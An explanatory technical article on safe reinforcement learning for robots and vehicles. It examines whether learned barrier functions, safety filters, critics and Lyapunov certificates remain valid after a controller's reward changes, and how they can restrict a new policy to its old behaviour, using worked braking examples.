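# Learned safety certificates after a reward change: what carries over and what ties them to the old policy

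## What a learned safety certificate is, and what a new reward leaves unchanged

A learned safety certificate is a function, fitted to data, whose values indicate whether a controlled system such as a robot or a car can stay out of danger. Engineers often train one alongside a controller and use it to block the controller's dangerous actions. Tasks change more often than physics does. For example, a warehouse robot trained to save battery may later have to save time, while its motors and what counts as a collision stay the same. Whether the old certificate still works after such a change, and whether it also biases the robot toward its old behavior, depends on exactly what it certifies.

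### Rewards, constraints and a vehicle that has to stop

In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error. At each step the system is in a state $s$, the controller takes an action $a$, and the dynamics (a possibly random rule) determine the next state from $s$ and $a$. The policy $\pi$ is the rule the controller uses to choose an action in each state. A reward $r(s,a)$ scores every step. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes the goal of training as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

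*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses an example small enough to work by hand. A vehicle moves towards a fixed obstacle. Its state is the distance $d$ to the obstacle and the speed $v$. The only action is the acceleration $a$, which lies between −10 m/s² (full braking) and 0 (coasting). The reward is $-a^2$, so lighter braking earns more reward. The failure states are those with $d<0$, in which the vehicle has hit the obstacle.

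There are two common ways to write the safety requirement. One is to charge a constraint cost $c(s)$ for unsafe events, separately from the reward, and to cap its expected total at a budget $b$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t)\Big] \le b$$

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study a version of this problem that sets a budget for the expected total cost of a run. If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, a budget of 0.01 allows one crash in a hundred runs on average. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that such a budget tolerates rare catastrophes, and require the probability of ever entering a failure state to be zero.

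Strict avoidance usefully separates hopeless states, from which no policy can avoid failure, from the rest. A state can be hopeless before any failure occurs. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) mentions a drone that has not yet collided but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The vehicle needs $v^2/20$ metres to stop under full braking (treating time as continuous), so at 20 m/s it needs 20 metres. If the obstacle is only 15 metres away, a crash is certain whatever the policy does.

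A safe set is a set of non-failure states within which some policy can keep the system forever. Small safe sets are easy to find, since a robot that stays parked is safe. The interesting one is the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For the vehicle, this is the set where $d \ge v^2/20$.

### Four tools: barrier functions, filters, critics and Lyapunov functions

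A barrier function (short for control barrier function) lets a controller stay inside a safe set by checking one moment at a time. It is a function $h$ that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative on the failure states, with a limit on how fast it may fall. In the form that Hsu and colleagues give, every state in the set must offer at least one action for which

$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

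Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $a$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The condition allows $h to drop quickly deep inside the safe set but not at all at the edge, so the system cannot cross. For the vehicle, $h = d - v^2/20$ works because its rate of change is $-v(1+a/10)$, which is zero under full braking. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses a discrete-time version, which requires that some action leave $h$ at the next step no lower than $(1-\alpha)$ times its present value, where $\alpha$ is now a constant between 0 and 1. Some papers flip the sign, so that the function is negative in the safe set.

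The safety filter is the component that uses the certificate. It takes the action $a_{\text{prop}}$ that the policy proposes and returns the nearest action that meets the barrier condition:

$$\phi(s,a_{\text{prop}}) = \arg\min_a \|a-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

With $\alpha(h)=h$, the vehicle's condition becomes $a \le 10(h/v-1)$. At 20 m/s and 40 metres from the obstacle, every action passes. At 30 metres the filter changes coasting to braking at 5 m/s², and at 20 metres it imposes full braking. A cruder filter switches to an emergency policy only when the original policy's action would take the system out of the safe set. This is less restrictive, though Hsu and colleagues note that the switching can make motion erratic near the set's edge. A filter's behaviour therefore depends on its rule as well as on the function behind it. Yang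 and colleagues point out that the barrier condition is stricter than only requiring the next state to be safe, even when both use the same function.

A safety critic estimates risk for a state and an action together. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, who pre-trained critics for use on later tasks, write $I(s)=1$ for failure states and $I(s)=0$ for all others, and train the critic towards

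$$Q^\pi(s,a) = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The result is the discounted probability of failure if the system takes action $a$ now and policy $\pi$ picks every action afterwards. A filter can then reject any action whose value exceeds a threshold. Those later actions matter a great deal. Let the vehicle, at 30 metres and 20 m/s, coast for a tenth of a second. If the policy that follows brakes fully, the vehicle stops with 8 metres to spare and the critic's correct value is zero. If the policy that follows brakes at only 5 m/s², the vehicle hits the obstacle about two seconds later and the correct value is high. The state, the action and the physics are the same in both cases.

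Lyapunov functions are older. A Lyapunov function is non-negative and does not rise (or steadily falls) along the system's path, and control engineers have long used such functions to show that a system settles at a chosen point. That property is stability, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, separate from safety: a car that wanders around an empty car park all day is safe without being stable. Chow and colleagues put the idea to work on budgets. They start from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ already known to be safe, and look for a function $L$ with

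$$L(s) \ge c(s) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\big[L(s')\big], \qquad L(s_0) \le b$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. One can read $L(s)$ as the allowance of constraint cost still available from state $s$. Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state also stays within the budget.

### Where the data come from

For the vehicle, we can find $h$ by hand. Exact numerical methods work only up to about six continuous state variables, according to Hsu and colleagues, and a walking robot has far more. Engineers therefore train a neural network to serve as the certificate. Jin and colleagues penalise the network at each sampled state where it violates a barrier condition, while Srinivasan and colleagues adjust theirs until the two sides of the critic's equation match on recorded steps. Both methods enforce the conditions only at the samples and rely on the network to generalise elsewhere.

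The samples usually come from running a policy. Data are on-policy if the policy now in training produced them, and off-policy if a different one did, including an earlier version of the same policy. Off-policy methods store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. *FAITH* (2026), a recent method for high-dimensional systems, trains the task policy on on-policy runs, and the safety critic and the filter on the buffer. Reuse saves data, but Srinivasan and colleagues warn that if the buffer still holds runs of an early, reckless policy, a cautious action can look dangerous because reckless ones came after it.

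### The safety of one policy and the best achievable safety

Some certificates describe what one specific policy achieves, while others describe the best that any policy could achieve. The coasting vehicle example showed this distinction, and most of the later evidence depends on it.

So, Serlin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, make the difference precise. Let $g(s)$ be a function that is positive exactly in the failure states (for the vehicle, $g=-d$). Follow a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ and record the worst value that $g$ ever reaches:

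$$V^\pi(s) = \sup_{t\ge 0}\, g(s_t^\pi)$$

The policy $\pi$ avoids failure forever from any state $s$ where $V^\pi(s)\le 0$. So et al. prove that $V^\pi$ is a valid barrier function (with the sign flipped) for any policy. If $\pi$ is the best possible safety policy, $V^\pi$ is the classical Hamilton–Jacobi value function, which defines the maximal safe set. If $\pi$ is suboptimal, the set where $V^\pi(s)\le 0$ may be smaller.

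Suppose the vehicle's old policy trained only from distant starts, where light braking always sufficed, and never brakes harder than 5 m/s². Its safe set is $d\ge v^2/10$. At 20 m/s, this set requires a distance of 40 metres, while the maximal set requires only 20. Every state between the two boundaries is safe, but this certificate classifies it as unsafe. The opposite error can't occur, because any policy's safe region lies inside the maximal one by definition, as Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If $\pi$ avoids failure from a state, then at least one policy does.

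To tell which sort a certificate is, one has to look at how the engineers computed it and whose future behaviour they used in the computation. The name is not enough, because "barrier function" and "reachability function" can each refer to either sort. The 2024 tutorial by Yang and colleagues describes a reachability function as tied to a policy, typically the optimal one but possibly another.

### Changing the reward and nothing else

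Suppose the operator now changes the reward to favour reaching the obstacle as soon as possible and stopping there. The vehicle's brakes and what counts as a crash stay the same.

By definition, the maximal safe set depends on the dynamics and the failure states but not on the reward, so a new reward leaves it unchanged. Oh and colleagues conclude that engineers need to compute a safety filter only once for any number of task policies, provided that the dynamics and the failure states stay the same. Similarly, the set of policies that stay within a budget depends on the dynamics, the constraint cost, the starting state and the budget itself, but not on the reward.

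The best policy does change a lot. When the vehicle starts 100 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the old reward (ignoring discounting) favours braking at about 2.7 m/s² at first and easing off evenly to zero as the vehicle stops at the obstacle, which takes 15 seconds. The new reward favours holding full speed for 80 metres and then braking as hard as possible, for a total of 6 seconds. Both trips stay inside the maximal safe set, but the second runs along its edge during the hard braking.

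All this assumes that safety is defined separately from the reward. Oh and colleagues also trained a baseline agent with no explicit constraint. Its episodes ended at a failure, so by crashing it lost all the reward it might still have earned. A new reward could remove that incentive to avoid crashing. For example, if it deducts a point for each second of travel, a crash stops the deductions.

### Three questions about the old certificate

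"Does the certificate carry over?" is really three questions, and the evidence answers them differently.

A valid barrier function still protects the system after the reward changes, because its condition concerns states and available actions and holds regardless of which policy proposes them. Learned approximations are weaker. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with five random seeds each. One of their filters tested every proposed action by simulating an emergency manoeuvre after it, and allowed no violations. Another relied on the learned value function alone and allowed some, although fewer than either of the two unfiltered baselines. The experiment resembles a reward change because the safety training used no task reward, so any task was equally new to the filter. However, it did not change the reward of a policy that had already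 been trained.

**Does it permit the new best behaviour?** A perfect filter does, meaning one that intervenes only when an action would leave the maximal safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that if a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the filtered system, running it through the same filter gives a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe one. A certificate of the old policy does not provide this guarantee. If a filter holds the impatient vehicle to $d\ge v^2/10$, the vehicle must start braking at 40 metres, and its fastest trip takes 7 seconds, although 6 would be safe. The extra second is an example of lock-in, where a certificate keeps behaviour near the old policy although the safety constraint would allow the change. The lock-in is fairly mild here because the filter preserves the old policy's braking limit but not its 15-second trip.

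**Is it accurate where the new policy goes?** On the old trip, the vehicle travelled at 20 m/s only at the start, 100 metres out. Under the new policy, it is still travelling at 20 m/s at 30 metres, a combination absent from the old records. Theory gives little assurance that the certificate is accurate in such states. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020) bounds the probability that a learned certificate fails on a new trajectory, and the bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training trajectories. But it applies only to trajectories of the same system from the same distribution of starting points, and a vehicle under a new policy is a different system in the paper's terms.

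Collecting the data with a dedicated safety policy does not solve this problem. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot handling a bag, where the replay buffer contains only the safety policy's actions. That policy may never grasp the bag, so the critic gets almost no training on the actions the task requires, such as dragging the bag along the table. For those actions, its estimates could be too low, which would let a dangerous action through, or too high, which would block a harmless one. When they are too high, even a critic meant to describe the maximal safe set can restrict the robot to the behavior in its old data.

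## Theory of barrier functions computed from one policy and used with another

After a reward change and retraining, the old certificate filters the actions of a new policy that was not used to train it. For barrier functions, So and colleagues proved in two short theorems that the certificate still protects the system in this case. The proofs also show where it restricts the new policy.

### Any policy yields a barrier function

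As before, $V^\pi(s)$ is the worst future value of the failure function $g$ from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. Write $\dot V^\pi(s,a)$ for the rate at which $V^\pi$ changes under action $a$. Two inequalities follow from the definition:

$$V^\pi(s)\ge g(s), \qquad \dot V^\pi(s,\pi(s))\le 0$$

The first holds because the future includes the present moment. The second holds because, as the system moves along the path of $\pi$, less and less of that path lies ahead, and the worst value over the remainder cannot exceed the worst value over the whole. (Where $V^\pi$ has a kink and no ordinary derivative, So and colleagues use a standard generalisation called the viscosity sense.)

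These inequalities prove Theorem 1, the result that $V^\pi$ gives a barrier function for any policy. With $h=-V^\pi$, $h$ is negative in every failure state, as the definition requires, because $g$ is positive there and so $V^\pi$ is too. The definition also requires that in every state with $h\ge 0$, some action satisfies $\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)$. The action $\pi(s)$ does so for every choice of $\alpha$, because it gives $\dot h\ge 0$, while $-\alpha(h)$ is zero or negative.

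The proof uses $\pi$ only to show that a suitable action exists. Even a policy that is bad at avoiding failure gives a valid barrier function, though the safe set may be empty.

By the same argument, the old policy's own action always passes the filter inside the safe set, so the filter only changes actions that differ from it. This matters for lock-in because, after a reward change, every intervention falls on new behaviour. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) uses this property for robot motions learned from human demonstrations. It computes the worst future value along each motion and builds a filter that applies no correction while the robot follows a safe demonstrated path, even one that passes close to an obstacle. This is ideal as long as the robot's task stays the same.

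### A floor on safety that is also a limit

By Theorem 2, when a new policy $\tilde\pi$ is filtered with the old $V^\pi$, the set of starting states from which the filtered policy stays safe is at least as large as the set from which $\pi$ stayed safe. This is because $\pi$ avoids failure from exactly the states with $V^\pi(s)\le 0$, and since $V^\pi$ is a barrier function, the filter keeps the system inside that set whatever actions $\tilde\pi$ outputs.

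So and colleagues interpret this as policy distillation, which means transferring what one policy has learned to another model. The value function encodes how $\pi$ stays safe, and the filter applies that knowledge to policies that lack it.

"At least as large" refers to the set of starting states. A system that starts inside the old safe set never leaves it, so the old set also limits where the new policy can go from those states. A braking example shows how restrictive this can be.

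Take a vehicle like the earlier one but with weaker brakes, whose limit is 8 m/s². The old policy brakes at 2 m/s² from any state until the vehicle stands still. It needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop from speed $v$, which gives

$$V^\pi(d,v)=\frac{v^2}{4}-d, \qquad h(d,v)=d-\frac{v^2}{4}$$

The old policy needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s, whereas full braking takes $v^2/16$, or 6.25 metres. The inherited certificate is sound, but at this speed it rules out all distances between 6.25 and 25 metres, which are also safe with full braking.

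Suppose a new reward favours reaching the obstacle early, and the filter acts only at the edge of the certified set. At the edge, $h$ must not fall. Its rate of change is $-v(1+a/2)$, so the filter requires braking of at least 2 m/s² there. The new reward favours the lightest braking allowed, so the vehicle brakes at exactly 2 m/s² over the last 25 metres, just as it would under the old policy. A trip that starts 100 metres out at 10 m/s takes 12.5 seconds, compared with about 10.6 seconds with the true limit.

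Vats and colleagues prove that their certified set is the largest one within which the robot stays safe under the nominal motion, and on that basis they call the certificate the least conservative possible. But the set is maximal only relative to that motion. In the braking example, the set $d\ge v^2/4$ is likewise maximal for a vehicle that always brakes at 2 m/s², yet it is much smaller than the set that is safe for a vehicle free to brake harder.

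### Exact values, known dynamics and verification

Both theorems are about the exact function $V^\pi$, but engineers have a network trained to approximate it. To train this network, So and colleagues collect runs of $\pi$ and store three things for each stretch of a run: the starting state, the worst value of $g$ along the way, and the final state. They then adjust the network until its value at the starting state equals the larger of the recorded worst value and its value at the final state. A large enough constant function also satisfies this equation. To rule it out, they train on a discounted version of the problem, which gives less weight to the distant future. The discounted solution is no longer a barrier function, so they gradually lower the discount rate to zero during training.

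They stress that claiming a safety guarantee for the resulting network requires verifying the barrier condition. They list three ways to do this: software that proves properties of neural networks, checks on sampled states, and statistical bounds on generalisation error. They also name the method's need for accurate dynamics as a limitation, because a filter that is safe in the model may be unsafe on the real machine.

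*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping group, tests these conditions more directly. It replaces the network with a simulation of a chosen "design policy", run from the current state at every control step. The simulation covers a finite horizon, and the paper proves that the result is a barrier function if the worst moment always falls within that horizon. On a simulated Segway, a 5-second horizon overestimated the safe set and the filter did not prevent failure, while 10 seconds was enough.

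Their flight tests with a small quadcopter show that errors in the dynamics can cause collisions. With one fixed setting of $\alpha$, the filter that assumed perfect dynamics collided on all six random flight plans past an obstacle, while a version that prepared for the worst of 64 sampled disturbances never did. The simpler filter could also avoid collisions if $\alpha$ was small enough, but the right value is hard to know beforehand. The reward did not change in these tests, but they suggest that the guarantee in Theorem 2 can fail in practice for reasons unrelated to the new policy, and that a policy that flies closer to the edge of the safe set leaves less room for such errors.

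Computing the certificate live also helps after a reward change, because the design policy is an input to the calculation and an engineer can replace it without retraining a network. In the braking example, replacing the 2 m/s² policy with one that brakes at 8 m/s² would immediately remove the forbidden band. Knoedler and colleagues note that any design policy is allowed but that a poor one gives a conservative set, and they leave the search for good ones to future work.

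### Recomputing the certificate from the filtered policy

So and colleagues propose a different remedy for a poor initial policy. They treat the old policy and the filter together as a new policy, compute its worst-value function, build a new filter from that function, and repeat. This is a form of policy iteration, the classical method of alternately evaluating a policy and improving it. One can similarly recompute Lyapunov functions each round.

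Theorem 2 guarantees that the safe set does not shrink from one round to the next, but So and colleagues say only that one can "hope" for it to grow.

The braking example shows that the hope can fail. A vehicle that starts 15 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s is outside the inherited set, with $h=-10$, but full braking would stop it with almost 9 metres to spare. If the filter applies its condition outside the set too, with $\alpha(h)=h$, it requires braking of 4 m/s² at first and about 3 m/s² later, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at a little under 2 m/s. The filter only requires the shortfall in $h$ to shrink in proportion to its size, so $h$ approaches zero without reaching it. At a standstill $h$ equals the remaining distance, so a vehicle that stops with $h$ still negative has already hit the obstacle. The same thing happens from every start outside the set. The filtered policy is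 therefore safe from the same states as the old one, and recomputing returns the 25-metre boundary.

Braking fully whenever the vehicle is outside the old set solves the problem. The function $V^\pi$ changes at the rate $v(1+a/2)$, which is lowest under full braking. With this braking, the vehicle gets back inside in time from any distance of at least $v^2/16$, so a single round recovers the whole maximal set.

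The feasible policy iteration of Yang and colleagues follows a rule of this kind. In each round, the new policy maximises reward inside the region that the current policy keeps safe, and outside it minimises a function that measures future violations. They prove that the region never shrinks and that the method converges to the maximal safe set at a geometric rate. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and deterministic dynamics, so it does not apply directly to a neural network on a robot. Still, this kind of lock-in should disappear if the iteration converges before the reward changes, because the certificate then describes the maximal safe set, which does not depend on the starting policy. Some of that dependence remains if the engineers stopped early.

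### Tests with policies that the training never used

So and colleagues compared their method, using at most three rounds of recomputation, with several other ways of building a filter. These included two earlier kinds of neural barrier function, a hand-designed barrier function, and a filter that plans a short trajectory at every step.

Their simplest system was a double integrator, a point mass whose acceleration is the control input, like the braking vehicle. It had to stay between two position limits. They started from a poor policy, and after two rounds the certified set covered almost all of the true one. The theory allows this growth but doesn't guarantee it. They then tested the filter with a policy that wasn't used in training and applied no control. Only their filter kept the system safe when started from any state where that was possible, while interfering no more than necessary.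 On a simulated Segway, which had to keep its handlebar upright and stay within position limits, their filter also protected a clearly larger region than the alternatives did.

The F-16 simulation was harder, with 16 state variables and a limit on altitude. The test policy was designed to steer the aircraft nose-first towards the ground. The learned filter saved the aircraft for a much larger set of starting states than the other methods did.

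In the third simulation, two quadcopters had to stay within radio range of each other while avoiding an obstacle that could fly faster than they could. The initial policy flew them around a circle without accounting for either constraint. After two rounds, the share of unsafe starting states was close to zero, 90% lower than with the next best method. In a hardware version of this set-up, So and colleagues used two custom drones, with a walking Spot robot as the obstacle. The filter kept the drones clear of Spot and within range of each other. They report no failure rate for this demonstration.

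These experiments come fairly close to a reward change. The policy changed while the dynamics and failure states stayed fixed, as they would in retraining on a new reward, and a nose-dive is a harsher test of protection than most rewards would produce. The experiments are less informative about lock-in. None of the test policies was trained on a second reward, so there was no performance on a new task to measure. The certificates were also recomputed, so those in the tests may have been up to three rounds away from the policy that first supplied the data. A certificate inherited in one step, as in the braking example, could be much more restrictive.

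### What a better underlying policy is worth

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) analyzes how that restriction affects optimality. Its certificate relies on a backup policy that can bring the system into a small region already known to be safe, within a fixed time and without a failure. A filter allows an action only if it meets barrier conditions that keep this backup available. The paper proves that the best policy trained under the filter is optimal among all the policies that the backup can certify. If those policies include an optimal safe policy, the best policy trained under the filter is also optimal among all safe policies.

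In Yun and colleagues' first experiment, a simple vehicle followed a path that swung 2.5 metres to either side, but the safety constraint allowed only 1.8, so the reward pushed the vehicle against the constraint. They compared a standard hand-designed backup policy with one trained to reach the safe region quickly. The trained backup raised the measured size of the recoverable set from 0.23 to 0.33. The typical sideways tracking error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 metres, although the error in speed, which the reward weighted less than position, rose from 0.43 to 0.80 m/s. Both versions completed every test episode safely.

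In the second experiment, a simulated quadcopter followed a vertical loop with a ceiling cutting off the top. The trained backup could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, and tracking errors fell by roughly half.

Yun and colleagues changed the policy behind the certificate while keeping the reward, dynamics and failure states the same. A certificate based on a weaker policy gave equal safety but noticeably worse performance. This differs from keeping a certificate after the reward changes, but it isolates the effect of the policy behind the certificate. I expect an old task policy to be a weak backup more often than not, since nobody trained it to recover from difficult states.

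### When safety and performance separate completely

At the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Oh and colleagues presented their theorem that a perfect filter costs nothing in final performance, so that engineers can learn safety and the task separately. Its definition of such a filter is demanding. Let $\Omega^*$ be the maximal safe set, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contain the actions after which every possible next state lies in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ satisfies two conditions in every state of $\Omega^*$:

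$$\phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ for every } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The filter must always return a safe action, and it must leave every safe action alone. The theorem also assumes that such a filter exists, that every training episode starts inside $\Omega^*$, that the dynamics and the reward do not vary over time, and that the reward is bounded. (There are some technical conditions on the state and action spaces as well.)

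Under these assumptions, training is safe from the start with any learning algorithm. An algorithm known to converge on ordinary problems also converges with the filter in place, as long as its usual requirements, such as enough exploration, still hold.

The proof that the best filtered policy earns as much as the best safe one, which Oh and colleagues give in an extended version of the paper, rests on one equality. For any estimate $V$ of future reward,

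$$\sup_{a\in A}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\,|\,s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\}=\sup_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\,|\,s,a\big]\Big\}$$

On the left, the policy can choose any action and the filter corrects its choice, while on the right the policy can choose only safe actions. The two sides are equal because a perfect filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones. Repeatedly applying either side to an estimate leads to the same unique solution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both problems.

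The filter does not depend on the reward, but the theorem guarantees good performance only for a policy trained on the new reward with the filter in place, so it does not cover an old policy that has not been retrained.

A certificate computed from one policy will usually fail the second condition. In the braking example, coasting for a tenth of a second is safe at 20 metres and 10 m/s, but a filter based on the 25-metre boundary replaces it with braking. The arguments for safe training and for convergence still work with the smaller set in place of $\Omega^*$. The comparison with the best safe policy no longer holds, which leaves only the weaker kind of optimality that Yun and colleagues prove.

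Even a barrier function for the maximal set can fail the condition, because a barrier filter slows the approach to the set's edge. With $h=d-v^2/16$ and $\alpha(h)=h$, the filter starts interfering with coasting at 16.25 metres, although the vehicle could safely coast to 6.25 metres. With the inherited certificate and the same $\alpha$, it starts at 35 metres. Some of the lost freedom therefore comes from the filter's rule, and recomputing the certificate would not restore it.

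The Safety Gymnasium tests, in which there were fewer violations with the filters, also supported the claim about performance. In one task, a simulated car drove to a goal between pillars, and it earned about as much reward with either filter as without one. In the other, the car circled quickly inside a walled square. With the filter that simulated an emergency manoeuvre, it learned faster and reached a higher final reward than the unfiltered baselines. Oh and colleagues suggest that this was because the filter kept the car from wasting training time on crashes.

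However, they did not test the same filter under two rewards. The two tasks had different obstacles, sensor inputs and safety margin functions. For the filter that relied on the learned value function alone, they tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations, which was 0.4 for the first task and 0.1 for the second. The task reward therefore influenced that filter through the choice of threshold, so anyone who reuses such a filter under a new reward should probably check the threshold again.

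### How much error a barrier function can absorb

A learned value function is never exact, so it matters how wrong it can be before the guarantee fails. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) answer this in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* for a certificate trained with an artificial reward, separate from any task. The reward is 1 for each step without failure and 0 at a failure, which ends the episode. Let $V^*$ be the highest expected discounted total of this reward. $V^*$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$ from a state where the system can stay safe forever, and at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$ from a state where failure is certain within $k$ steps under any policy.

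Suppose every hopeless state leads to failure within $H$ steps. There is then a gap of $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ between the values of safe and hopeless states, and subtracting any threshold $R$ inside the gap turns $V^*$ into a barrier function. A learned approximation $V$ works too if its error is below $\varepsilon$ in every state, where

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma^H}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon<R\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\varepsilon$$

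The error may therefore be almost half of the gap on each side. The constant $\alpha$ in the discrete-time barrier condition must also be at least $2\varepsilon/\big(\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon-R\big)$.

Tan and colleagues call the bound very permissive. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=10$, values run from 0 to 100 and the formula allows an error of about 45 (the paper gives 47). But the allowed error is smaller for systems that take longer to fail, falling to about 18 for $H=100$ and 0.3 for $H=500$.

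The bound is of little use for a certificate computed from one old policy, because it measures error against the value of the best possible policy. For the braking vehicle at 20 metres and 10 m/s, with ten steps per second, the best policy stops in time, so $V^*=100$. The old policy hits the obstacle after about 28 steps, which gives it a value of roughly 24, a difference of 76. At speeds up to 10 m/s, an unavoidable crash happens within 13 steps, so the theorem allows an error of only about 44. An exact estimate of the old policy's value can therefore fall far outside the bound. The guarantee for policy-specific certificates has to come from Theorem 1 of So and colleagues, which uses the worst future value instead of a discounted total.

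"In every state" is also a strong requirement, because it includes states that only the new policy reaches, where data may be missing.

Tan and colleagues found in experiments on cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole, that a high task score does not guarantee that a network meets the barrier conditions. They sampled states and measured the share in which each network met the conditions. A plain network met them in 48% of states, although the policy derived from it scored 493 out of 500. Restricting the network's output to the possible range of values raised the share to 75%, with a score of 500. Also training the network directly on failure states brought the share close to 100%. Tan and colleagues then used the networks to filter a policy that chose actions at random. Networks that met the conditions in more states generally prevented more failures, but even the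 best one did not prevent all of them.

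## Theory of Lyapunov constraints built around a baseline policy

Chow and colleagues build their Lyapunov function for a cost budget from a baseline policy. Their proof that the function permits the best policy assumes that the best policy is close to this baseline. A new reward does not affect their safety proof, but it can move the best policy far from the baseline.

### Why every permitted policy meets the budget

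Recall that $L$ starts at no more than $b$ and, under the baseline $\pi_B$, covers the immediate constraint cost plus its own expected next value. It is also zero once the episode has ended. Chow and colleagues permit any policy $\pi$ that passes the same test in every state:

$$c(s)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[L(s')\big]\le L(s)$$

Applying this test again and again along a run gives

$$L(s_0)\;\ge\; c(s_0)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[L(s_1)]\;\ge\; c(s_0)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_1)+L(s_2)]\;\ge\;\dots\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t)\Big]$$

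$L$ is zero when the episode ends, so the expected total cost of $\pi$ is at most $L(s_0)$, which is at most $b$.

Neither the reward nor the baseline appears in this argument. The baseline matters earlier, in finding a suitable $L$, because a policy known to meet the budget supplies one immediately. Chow and colleagues mention the policy that minimises constraint cost as one possible baseline. That policy depends only on the dynamics and the constraint cost, so it does not go out of date when the reward changes.

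The same construction applies to a limit on the probability of failure. One extends the state with a flag that records whether a failure has happened, and assigns a cost of 1 to the first failure only. The expected total cost then equals the probability of ever failing.

### Dividing up the unused budget

Let $C_B(s)$ be the expected constraint cost from state $s$ onwards under the baseline. Setting $L=C_B$ satisfies all the conditions but is needlessly strict, because in every state the new policy's actions may cost no more on average than the baseline's, even if the baseline uses only a fifth of the budget.

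Chow and colleagues loosen the test by adding a fictitious charge $\eta(s)\ge 0$, the slack, to the constraint cost of each state:

$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t)+\eta(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

The expected total slack over a baseline run may not exceed the unused budget, $b-C_B(s_0)$. To decide how to distribute the slack, the paper first maximises its sum over all states, on the grounds that more slack permits more policies. The solution puts all the slack on the state that the baseline visits least often. If the unused budget is 4 and the baseline visits that state on average once in a hundred runs, the state gets a slack of 400 and every other state gets none.

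A simpler option gives every state the same slack. With $N_B$ for the expected length of a baseline episode,

$$\eta=\frac{b-C_B(s_0)}{N_B}$$

The test for a new policy then becomes a separate rule for each state:

$$\sum_a\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\big)\,Q_L(s,a)\le\eta$$

Here $Q_L(s,a)$ is the expected total of costs and charges if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the baseline. In each state, the average of $Q_L$ over the new policy's actions may exceed the baseline's expected total from that state by at most $\eta$.

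An action that lowers the expected cost without lengthening the episode always satisfies the Lyapunov constraint, however different it is from the old policy's action. The certificate roughly limits the expected cost in each state to the old policy's level, so it restricts optimisation of a new reward only where that reward favours a higher cost.

### How close the best policy has to be

Some choice of slack would always suit the best policy $\pi^*$, according to a lemma in the 2018 paper: with the right extra charge in each state, possibly a negative one, $L$ equals the expected cost of $\pi^*$ itself. But to compute that charge one must already know $\pi^*$. Chow and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound, $2\bar T c_{\max}D_{TV}(s)$, where $\bar T$ is the longest possible episode, $c_{\max}$ is the highest constraint cost of a single step, and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation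 distance between the two policies in state $s$:

$$D_{TV}(s)=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi^*(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\big|$$

This distance is 0 if the policies choose identically and 1 if they never choose the same action.

The bound has to fit into the unused budget at every step of an episode, and that is where the limit on distance comes from. Assumption 1 of the paper, solved for the distance, reads

$$\max_s D_{TV}(s)\le\min\left\{\frac{b-C_B(s_0)}{2\bar T^2c_{\max}},\;\;\frac{1}{2\bar T}\cdot\frac{\bar Tc_{\max}-\bar C}{\bar Tc_{\max}+\bar C}\right\}$$

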